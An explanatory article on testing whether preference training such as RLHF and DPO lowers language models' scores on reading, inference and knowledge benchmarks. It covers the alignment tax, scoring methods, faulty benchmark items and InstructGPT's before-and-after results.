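# Testing whether preference training harms a language model's understanding of text

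## Preference training and why its side effects are checked

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model, in which developers adjust the model to produce more of the responses people like. To create the training data, a person or another AI model reads two or more responses to the same prompt and marks which is better. Developers use this stage to make models more helpful and less prone to harmful or false statements. These goals have little to do with how well a model reads a passage or draws inferences from it, but training for them changes the model and could affect those abilities too. Researchers therefore rerun standard tests of reading, inference and knowledge afterwards to see whether the model has lost ability.

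### From raw text to preferences

The sequence begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of its knowledge and its grasp of language come from this stage. However, it learns to continue text, which is not the same as answering. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a pretrained model made by OpenAI. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments.

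Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them. For InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI built from GPT-3, about 40 contractors wrote the example responses, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. Preference training then starts from the resulting model. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The supervised and reinforcement learning runs for the largest InstructGPT model together took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. This training is therefore short, covers a fairly narrow set of requests, and starts from a model that already has nearly all its skills.

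A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number, $r(x,y)$. Its predicted probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% if the two rewards are equal and about 88% if the reward for $y_w$ is higher by 2.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the score. The full objective subtracts a penalty:

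$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ is its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The penalty is also averaged over those prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed and is normally a copy of the SFT model from which training began. The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets how heavily the penalty counts.

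The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The divergence measures how much more probable the trained model's responses have become than they were under the reference, averaged on a log scale. A response that is now four times as probable contributes $\log 4$, about 1.39, to the average. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour responses that the reference would rarely have given. As Nathan Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on RLHF, it is not a true distance. Swapping the two models generally gives a different number.

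Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: take each response's probability under the reference, multiply it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Putting what remains into the preference formula yields a loss, a quantity for training to make small:

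$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_w)-\beta\,g(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The average runs over a stored set of prompts, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The quantity $g(y)$ compares a response's current probability with its probability under the reference. The loss depends only on the difference between $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$, and it falls as that difference grows. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that the preferred response can itself become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must then go to responses that no judge saw.

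### What the KL term restrains

Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and keeps the responses varied. They do not present it as a safeguard for old skills. The penalty is also an average over the training prompts, which need not include any questions about long passages. A model might therefore stay close to the reference on requests for emails and recipes but still shift on passage questions, because the same weights handle both. Even on the training prompts, the penalty measures only the amount of change, not whether it affects tone or comprehension.

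Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, show that KL divergence limits how far a test score can move if the divergence is measured on that test's own prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a similar proof for answers many tokens long. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 on a reading test's prompts would allow a change of up to ten percentage points. Ordinary preference training does not penalise divergence on those prompts, so a small KL in the training log does not guarantee a small change in the reading score.

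Drift on the training prompts gives some information about how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated sets of questions. A curve based on KL divergence, measured on the new task, accounted for about 71% of the variation in how much the models forgot. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and in some cases a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting. Both studies concern average losses, and *RL's Razor* rewarded correct answers rather than responses people preferred. The most direct evidence on preference training itself comes from InstructGPT, where raising $\beta$ lowered the reward and never fully restored performance on two reading tests. Some developers have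 since dropped the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning; Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two models from 2026.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what is lost by making a model behave well. Wiktionary's entry on *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it broadly, for any competence people give up by insisting on an AI that tries to do what they want. In work on test scores, it usually has the narrower meaning of ability lost as a side effect of training a model to be helpful, honest or harmless.

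Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested the general worry that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models." They used prompting rather than preference training. They placed 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before each problem and compared scores with and without them. On programming problems, the smaller models did worse with the conversations and the two largest did better. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the conversations. The Anthropic team cautioned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

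Ouyang and colleagues argue that a few lost points matter for safety because a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable on these tasks". Jan Leike, who co-wrote that paper, explains why in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If several companies have equally good pretrained models and one loses performance on a task by aligning its model, customers who care about that task can switch to a competitor at little cost. Leike thinks that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in this situation. He also proposes expressing the tax as added computing cost. For example, if the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its old score, the tax is 100%.

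The argument also depends on customers wanting what the test measures. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers were doing with its models at the time. Leike grants that the tax was negative for most uses, because a raw pretrained model is hard to get help from. So a lower score on a reading test creates commercial pressure mainly where users depend on that kind of reading, or where the lower score reflects a wider loss.

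### Why a score may fall

Preference training may have weakened the model's reading comprehension itself. An update that makes one kind of response more probable also changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, including reading comprehension. Khan and colleagues describe this problem in supervised fine-tuning. When the model has drifted towards its own wording of a correct answer, training makes large corrections to bring it back to the reference wording, and these can disturb features that unrelated abilities depend on.

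The other possibility is that the model can still work out the answer but now responds differently. If a test expects "1876", a strict scorer will mark the model wrong for writing two polite sentences about the period or saying that historians disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and they suspect this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility. Such hedging may annoy users as much as ignorance would, but a clearer prompt may fix it, whereas a damaged skill needs more training. The total score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes further experiments.

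### The before-and-after check

The basic check uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers run it on the starting checkpoint, the saved model from just before the training step under study, and again on the trained model. If $S_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$, the result is

$$\Delta_b=S_b(\text{trained model})-S_b(\text{starting checkpoint})$$

and a negative value means a loss. Everything else has to stay fixed: the questions, the wording and layout of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, and the rule for scoring. This is more than tidiness. When Askell and colleagues varied the formatting of LAMBADA, scores moved by a much larger margin than the effect they had set out to measure. A change of layout between the two runs could easily create a tax, or hide one.

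A study that uses several benchmarks also needs a way to combine the differences. Khan and colleagues replace every gain with zero and then average, so that an improvement on one benchmark cannot cancel a loss on another. For example, changes of −4, +6 and −2 points have an ordinary average of zero but a forgetting score of −2. This method biases the score downward. A model that had lost nothing would still tend to score slightly below zero, because chance lowers some benchmark results and raises others, and the formula counts only the drops.

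The choice of starting checkpoint matters at least as much. For preference training it should be the model that entered that step, usually the SFT model. Comparing with the pretrained model adds two changes together:

$$S_{\text{preference}}-S_{\text{pretrained}}=(S_{\text{SFT}}-S_{\text{pretrained}})+(S_{\text{preference}}-S_{\text{SFT}})$$

Supervised fine-tuning can lower a model's scores substantially before any preference training takes place. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions, its mathematics score rose from 48.1% to 62.4%, but its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. If a later preference step had raised the science score to 48%, comparing the final model with the pretrained one would have shown a loss of 18.9 points, even though the preference step itself gained 2.8.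 This case is extreme because the training covered one narrow subject and continued well past the point where performance on held-out examples began to worsen. The supervised stage of a general assistant uses far more varied material. Still, Shenfeld and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning reduced their models' performance on earlier tasks much more than reinforcement learning did, for similar gains on the new task.

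The pretrained model is the right baseline for measuring how much performance is lost over the whole process of turning a raw model into an assistant, which is how Leike defines the performance tax. Ouyang and colleagues report both GPT-3 and the SFT model as baselines, so readers can separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training. Developers now often run many rounds of feedback and training, by Lambert's account, and may add further reinforcement learning after the preference step, which makes the effects harder to separate. The right checkpoint for comparison may then be in the middle of the sequence, and outside researchers can use it only if the developer has released it.

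## The benchmarks and how answers are scored

A before-and-after check compares two scores on the same benchmark. The meaning of a change in score depends on what the questions require and on the rule for marking an answer correct. Researchers use the phrase "language understanding" for a wide range of tests, which differ in where the answer comes from. Some questions come with a passage that contains the answer. Others require an inference from a sentence or a short scene. Many supply no passage and test what the model learned in training. A model could lose facts and still read well, so a lower score on one kind of test need not mean a lower score on the others.

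### Answers in a supplied passage

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, version 2 (SQuADv2), tests whether a model can find an answer in a paragraph and detect when there is none. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, combined questions from the first version with more than 50,000 new ones that look answerable but are not. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called. The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, so the model should decline to answer, but the eagle law is a tempting wrong answer.

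For the InstructGPT tests, OpenAI used the 11,873 items of the public development set and told the model to reply "Not in background" where the passage gave no answer. That reply is correct for 5,945 items, so a model that always gave it would score about 50 out of 100 without reading anything. The score depends on how readily a model declines to answer as well as on how well it reads. Crowdworkers scored 89.5 on a separate test set when Rajpurkar and colleagues combined several people's answers by majority vote.

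DROP, short for Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs, adds counting, sorting and arithmetic. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages and accepted only those that an existing question-answering system got wrong. In one item, the passage lists the shares of five age groups in a city's population. The largest group is 18 to 24, at 55.2%, followed by 25 to 44, at 15.3%. The question is which age group had the second most people, and the target answer is "25 to 44". In a sample of 350 questions, a reader needed an average of 2.18 separate pieces of the passage, and 28.8% of the questions involved subtraction. A lower DROP score can therefore come from weaker arithmetic rather than weaker reading. Experts scored 96.4, and the best system at the time scored 32.7.

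In QuAC (Question Answering in Context), the questions form a conversation about a paragraph, so the model may have to use earlier questions and answers to work out what "he" or "that year" refers to. RACE comes from English exams for Chinese middle and high school students and has four options per question. BoolQ pairs a passage with a yes-or-no question. The model only has to choose from a fixed list in RACE and BoolQ, but must produce the answer or decline in the other three benchmarks.

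### Inference from a short text

In Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), the model must decide whether a claim follows from a short text. For example, one text describes a magnetic-levitation train system that appears technically ready for commercial use. The claim that the system is in commercial use does not follow from that text.

A Winograd schema tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry", the grammar allows "she" to be either woman, but readers use what they know about hunger to tell that it is Joan. WinoGrande is a much larger collection of similar problems, with a blank to fill instead of a pronoun. A system can sometimes choose correctly just by relying on which words tend to occur together, and *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) questions whether high scores on such tests show common sense.

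HellaSwag describes a situation and offers four ways it might continue. In one example, a woman is chasing a dog outside, trying to bathe it, and the right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the situations and true endings from video captions and WikiHow instructions, and had a language model write the wrong endings. They then trained a second model to tell true endings from machine-written ones, replaced the wrong endings it easily identified, and repeated the process. Finally, human workers removed wrong endings that seemed realistic. People scored 95.6% on the finished benchmark, while BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 47.3% even after training on the task.

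LAMBADA consists of passages from books with the last word missing. People can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone, so a model scores better if it keeps track of the earlier text.

### Knowledge without a passage

Despite its name, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is largely a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law. In one medical question, a patient has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery with moderate bleeding, and the model must identify which blood vessel the surgeon damaged. Reading the question carefully is not enough, because the model must already know which vessels supply the parathyroid glands.

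ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, contains school science questions split into an easy set and a challenge set. OpenBookQA also covers elementary science, and its questions combine a basic fact with everyday knowledge. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions with short answers. It also includes documents to go with the questions, but researchers often leave them out to test a model's memory.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tend to draw a common wrong answer, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. OpenAI reported the share of answers that were true and the share that were both true and informative, because a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. Preference training often aims to reduce false statements, so a gain on TruthfulQA may show that the training reached its goal, but it is weak evidence about whether the model still understands text as well as it did before.

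The table below summarizes each benchmark. Sizes marked "in all" include training questions, while the others count only the questions researchers use to test models.

| Benchmark | Task | Items | Usual metric | Score without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Find the answer in a paragraph or decline | 11,873 | F1, exact match | About 50 by always declining |
| DROP | Count, compare or calculate from a passage | 9,536 | F1, exact match | Near 0 |
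| QuAC | Answer successive questions on a paragraph | 7,306 | F1 | Above 0 by always declining |
| RACE | Answer school reading questions | About 100,000 in all | Accuracy | 25% |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a passage | 15,942 in all | Accuracy | 50%, or about 62% by always saying yes |
| RTE | Decide whether a claim follows | 277 | Accuracy | 50% |
| Winograd | Say what a pronoun refers to | 104 | Accuracy | 50% |
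| WinoGrande | Fill a blank with one of two words | 1,267 | Accuracy | 50% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation | 10,042 | Accuracy | 25% |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | About 10,000 in all | Accuracy | Near 0 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 15,908 in all | Accuracy | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer hard school science questions | 2,590 in all | Accuracy | About 25% |
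| OpenBookQA | Answer elementary science questions | 5,957 in all | Accuracy | 25% |
| TriviaQA | Answer quiz questions | About 95,000 in all | Exact match, F1 | Near 0 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 817 | Share of true answers | Depends on the format |

For a multiple-choice item with $q$ options, random guessing is right with probability $1/q$. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) distinguishes this from always picking the commonest label, which can score higher, as it does on BoolQ. The floor affects how serious a loss is. A common adjustment maps the guessing score $b$ to zero and a perfect score to one:

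$$r=\max\left(0,\frac{y-b}{1-b}\right)$$

where $y$ is the raw score. Suppose a model falls from 65% to 60%. On a test with two options, its adjusted score falls from 0.30 to 0.20, so it has lost a third of its margin over guessing. With four options, the same five points cost it only an eighth.

The more items a benchmark has, the smaller the change researchers can detect. One item changes the score by almost a percentage point on the 104-item Winograd set but by a hundredth of a point on HellaSwag. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares five pretrained models and reports 95% margins of error of two to three points for ARC-Challenge scores and under one point for MMLU scores.

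Many of these tests were hard when they appeared and no longer are. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. By mid-2024, several leading models had reached about 88%, close to the MMLU paper's estimate of 89.8% for human experts. Developers have since partly replaced MMLU with harder tests.

### Scoring by likelihood

With multiple-choice items, a researcher can get an answer without having the model write anything. The method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens. Biderman and colleagues describe how it works in the LM Evaluation Harness, the widely used open-source testing software that they maintain:

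1. The software joins the first answer option to the end of the prompt.
2. It runs the model once on the joined text and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the option, given everything before it.
3. It adds up the logarithms of those probabilities.
4. It does the same for the other options and takes the one with the highest total as the model's answer.

For a prompt $x$ and an option $a_i$ made of tokens $a_i^1, a_i^2,\ldots$, the total is

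$$\ell_i=\sum_j \log P\big(a_i^j\mid x,\,a_i^1,\ldots,a_i^{j-1}\big)$$

Every extra token lowers the total, so this rule favours short options. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.10 and another has four tokens, each with probability 0.50. The totals are −2.30 and −2.77, so the short option wins. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −2.30 and −0.69, so the long option wins, even though the model is the same. For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared the averages per token.

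Models split text into tokens in different ways. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains that two models could give every piece of text the same probability and still get different averages per token. Dividing by the length in bytes or characters avoids this. The problem matters more when comparing unrelated models than in a before-and-after check, where both versions of the model normally split text the same way. Another option is to subtract the log probability the answer would have without the question, which corrects for phrases that are common everywhere.

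Averaging can also overcorrect for length, favoring longer endings. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a study of HellaSwag, that average log probabilities tended to rise with the length of the ending, partly because later words are easier to predict when more text precedes them. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, was right on 72% of the items whose correct ending was the longest and on 59% of the rest.

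The question format affects scores at least as much as the normalisation does. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the software compares the probabilities of the four letters. A hybrid format lists the options but compares their full texts. Biderman and colleagues ran the same models on ARC-Challenge in the cloze and lettered formats, without worked examples in the prompt. Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, scored 50.1% in the cloze format and 72.4% in the lettered one. Falcon-7B, a model of similar size, fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. To do well in the lettered format, a model must know the science and be able to match an answer to its letter, so a training stage that taught only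 the second skill would still raise the score.

The choice of evaluation setup can reverse a comparison between models. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested six small models that differed only in the Norwegian text used to train them. They scored the models under two setups with different formats, normalisation, metrics and averaging methods. The two rankings were largely in reverse order, and the model that came first under one setup came last under the other. The team found the cloze format more informative for small models, while the lettered format became increasingly competitive for larger ones.

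Accuracy also does not reflect changes in probability that leave the top option the same. Qian and colleagues point out that raising the probability of the right answer does not improve a model's score until that answer overtakes the others. Likewise, if the right option's share of the probability falls from 70% to 40% and the other three options have 20% each, the item still counts as correct. Researchers can detect such losses earlier by reporting the probability itself.

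### Scoring written answers

A model has to write its answer when an item has no list of options or when the provider of a commercial model does not release the model's probabilities. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only the instructions and the item. In few-shot testing, it also contains several worked examples that show the expected form of the answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI included four extra passages with questions and answers in the few-shot version of DROP and 15 extra examples in most of the shorter tasks. OpenAI had the model choose the most probable token at each step, and it cut off the response at the first line break.

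The software then compares the response with a target answer. Exact match gives one point if the two are the same after minor clean-up, such as removing "the" and "a", and zero otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the response's words that are in the target, with recall, the share of the target's words that are in the response:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

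Take the DROP item about age groups, with its target "25 to 44", and suppose the model writes "second most people were aged 25 to 44". Three of the eight words match, so precision is 3/8. The response contains the whole target, so recall is 1. F1 is

$$\frac{2\times 0.375\times 1}{0.375+1}\approx 0.55$$

The answer is right, but it scores only about half as much as "25 to 44" alone would, and its exact-match score would be zero. A model that got every item right in this style would score about 55 out of 100.

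F1 can also be too high. The wrong answer "18 to 24" would get an F1 of 0.33 because it shares the word "to" with the target. Dua and colleagues therefore set the score to zero when the numbers in the response and the target do not match. When several people supplied acceptable answers, their scorer uses the one that gives the response the highest score.

Declining to answer creates a similar problem. The official SQuADv2 rule gives full credit for abstaining on an unanswerable question and none for any other response. A chat model has no separate way to abstain, so OpenAI compared the model's words with the phrase "Not in background". "The passage does not name the treaty" means the same thing but shares only the word "not" with that phrase, so it would get very little credit.

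Errors in scoring software can be larger than the effects researchers want to measure. *Open LLM Leaderboard* describes what happened when Hugging Face added DROP to its public ranking of open models. Most models scored below 10 out of 100. When a model answered "10" and then started a new line, the software failed to recognise the number and marked the answer wrong. It also stopped each response at the first full stop, which cut "12.25" to "12", and none of the models examined got any decimal answer right. Some of the better models copied the layout of the worked examples and wrote another passage after their answer, which lowered their F1. When Hugging Face kept only the text before the first line break, DROP scores correlated well with the models' results on other tests. A full correction would have meant rerunning more than half of the examples, so the company removed DROP from the ranking.

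A before-and-after check would score both versions of a model with the same faulty software, but the fault would cancel out only if both versions ended their answers in the same way. Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the extraction code and the model's responses, because without them it is difficult to tell whether a model failed to follow the format or got the answer wrong.

The same team thinks written answers are closer to how people use chat models, while likelihood scoring better suits pretrained models that have not learned to follow instructions. A before-and-after check often includes both kinds of model, so neither method suits both equally well. Using another language model to judge the answers would avoid penalising harmless differences in wording, but the team notes that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being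 tested.

### Faults in the items

Even a perfect scorer would depend on the answer key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU is faulty. Virology was the worst subject. Of its sampled questions, 57% had faults, including 33% with a wrong key, 14% that were unclear, and 4% with more than one correct answer. In other subjects, some questions refer to a missing equation, and some legal questions assume American law without stating it. In a few chemistry questions, part of the question appears as option A.

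These faults can change a comparison between models. The largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th on the full virology sample, with 57%, but tied for first on the sound questions alone, with 93%. When a model is tested before and after training, a wrong answer in the key doesn't affect the comparison if the model gives the same answer both times. But if training leads the model to switch from the key's wrong answer to the correct one, the improvement is scored as a loss. Gema and colleagues also found that models did at least as well on the faulty questions in law and formal logic as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models had memorised the published answers.

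HellaSwag has few wrong answer keys but many badly written options. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to review all 10,042 validation items, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators. Gemini judged that the answer marked correct was not the best one in 1.1% of the items, and that several answers were acceptable in 8.0%. It flagged a grammatical mistake or typo in at least one wrong ending in 68.6% of the items, and a wrong ending that was implausible in itself in 85.1%. In one wrong ending, the recommended car seats are "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". A model can reject such an ending without considering the situation.

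To find out how often this happens, the team removed the description of the situation and left only the endings. On average, the models chose the same ending as before in 68% of cases, and on about 18% of the items all ten models chose the correct ending. The 68% figure doesn't show that the models ignore the description when they have it, because the same ending may be the most probable with or without it. Accuracy is easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5 32B, a larger open model, scored about 84% with the description and 62% without it. The description helps, but a model can score far above the 25% guessing rate by recognising well-formed text. If preference training changed which style of English a model assigns high probability to, its HellaSwag score could therefore change even if its ability to infer what happens next did not.

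An earlier version of HellaSwag had the same problem. Zellers and colleagues found that BERT scored 86.7% on it, and still scored 74.8% when given only the endings. They then built HellaSwag with a better text generator to remove such clues, but newer models can evidently use the clues that remain. WinoGrande is less prone to this problem because its options are single words. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the question text, the score of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, no better than guessing between two options.

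Reading tests contain errors, often about whether the passage answers the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 SQuADv2 items that they had labelled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer. BoolQ, conversely, includes some questions that the passage doesn't answer. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) reports that annotators marked 13% of the questions in a set drawn from BoolQ as unanswerable. One question was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage discussed the games without mentioning Australia. A model that has become more careful about what a passage supports would have good reason to decline to answer, but BoolQ accepts only yes or no.

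## Developers' comparisons of models before and after training

The organisations that build language models can best compare them before and after preference training, because they have the saved model from every stage, including unreleased ones, and can afford to test the largest versions. OpenAI published a detailed comparison for InstructGPT in 2022. The models are long out of date, but the results are still useful because OpenAI gave scores for each stage of training, both with and without worked examples in the prompt.

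### InstructGPT stage by stage

Ouyang and colleagues tested four versions of a model with 175 billion parameters: GPT-3, the SFT model, and two models trained with reinforcement learning. One of these, PPO, is named after proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the model. The other, PPO-ptx, also trained on ordinary pretraining text during the reinforcement learning, and is the model OpenAI normally means by "InstructGPT". The scores below are F1 for SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC, and accuracy for the rest.

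| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | Zero-shot | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| QuAC | Few-shot | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
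| HellaSwag | Few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | Zero-shot | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| RTE | Few-shot | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| Winograd | Zero-shot | 74.0 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| Winograd | Few-shot | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |

The PPO model did worst on questions about a passage. Its zero-shot SQuADv2 score was 43.7, against 57.7 for the SFT model. Declining to answer every question would score about 50, so the PPO model must have lost the equivalent of at least 750 questions that have no answer in the passage. It either answered when it should have declined or declined in words that the scorer did not recognise. On QuAC, it scored almost 11 points below the SFT model. The reward model had earlier trained on DROP and QuAC questions, but that did not prevent the PPO model's lower scores.

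On DROP, the training stage at which the score drops depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT and to 13.1 after PPO, so SFT accounts for about four-fifths of the loss. With four extra passages and their questions in the prompt, however, the SFT model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, so it had evidently kept the ability to find and compare numbers in a passage. The contractors' example responses may have taught it to write fuller answers, which F1 penalises. If so, the worked examples would have shown it that a few words were enough.

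Even with worked examples, the PPO model scored 8 to 14 points below the SFT model on all three passage tests. This makes it less likely that the PPO model simply misunderstood what kind of answer was required.

Results on the other tests are more mixed. On HellaSwag, the PPO model scored one point below the SFT model without examples in the prompt and almost two points above it with them. RTE scores rose by 13 points without examples, but GPT-3 had started barely above the 50% that guessing would give. With examples, the SFT model already scored 70.0%, and the PPO model got only three more questions right out of 277. Much of the gain without examples therefore probably came from learning to answer a yes-or-no question when asked one. All twelve scores for summarising news articles are identical to the twelve for summarising Reddit posts, almost certainly because of a copying error, so neither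 set is much use.

### The checkpoint that entered reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues started PPO from a different SFT model than the one in the table. The model in the table had gone through the example responses 16 times. The one used for PPO went through them only twice, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, because this worked better as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The table has no scores for that model, so the difference between the SFT and PPO columns is only a rough guide to what reinforcement learning did.

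The comparison can be misleading, as results for the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, show. Its zero-shot SQuADv2 score was 52.0 for GPT-3, 36.9 for SFT and 45.4 for PPO, which would mean that reinforcement learning repaired more than half of the damage from SFT. But OpenAI also tracked a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model during an unusually long training run, and its scores on both SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The model that entered reinforcement learning therefore scored higher than the SFT model in the table, and PPO made it worse. The same may be true at 175 billion parameters, in which case the table understates the harm from the preference step.

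### Mixing pretraining text back in

Early experiments had alerted OpenAI to the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, and PPO-ptx was its remedy. It adds a third term to the usual RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\log\pi_\theta(z)$ is the log probability that the model gives it. This term stays high only if the model remains good at predicting ordinary text. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the term's weight, which is zero for PPO and 27.8 for PPO-ptx. Training used eight pretraining examples for every response the model wrote, about two million in all, which doubled the training time.

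Increasing the KL penalty, a simpler approach, did not fix the losses. Ouyang and colleagues tried it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining text, using the original GPT-3 as the reference and raising $\beta$ as high as 2.0, 100 times the default. Setting $\gamma$ to 20 or more restored both scores on the same model but modestly lowered the reward.

The KL penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. Pretraining data covers a far wider range of writing, so a model that has to keep predicting it is less likely to lose general skills. OpenAI similarly concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical to repairing the loss.

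At 175 billion parameters, PPO-ptx recovered most of what PPO had lost. With worked examples in the prompt, it matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points on DROP. Without them, it was still more than four points behind on SQuADv2, and its DROP score of 15.2 was little better than PPO's 13.1. Such a small gain on DROP would be expected if the zero-shot loss came mainly from longer answers, since training the model to predict web text would do little to shorten them.

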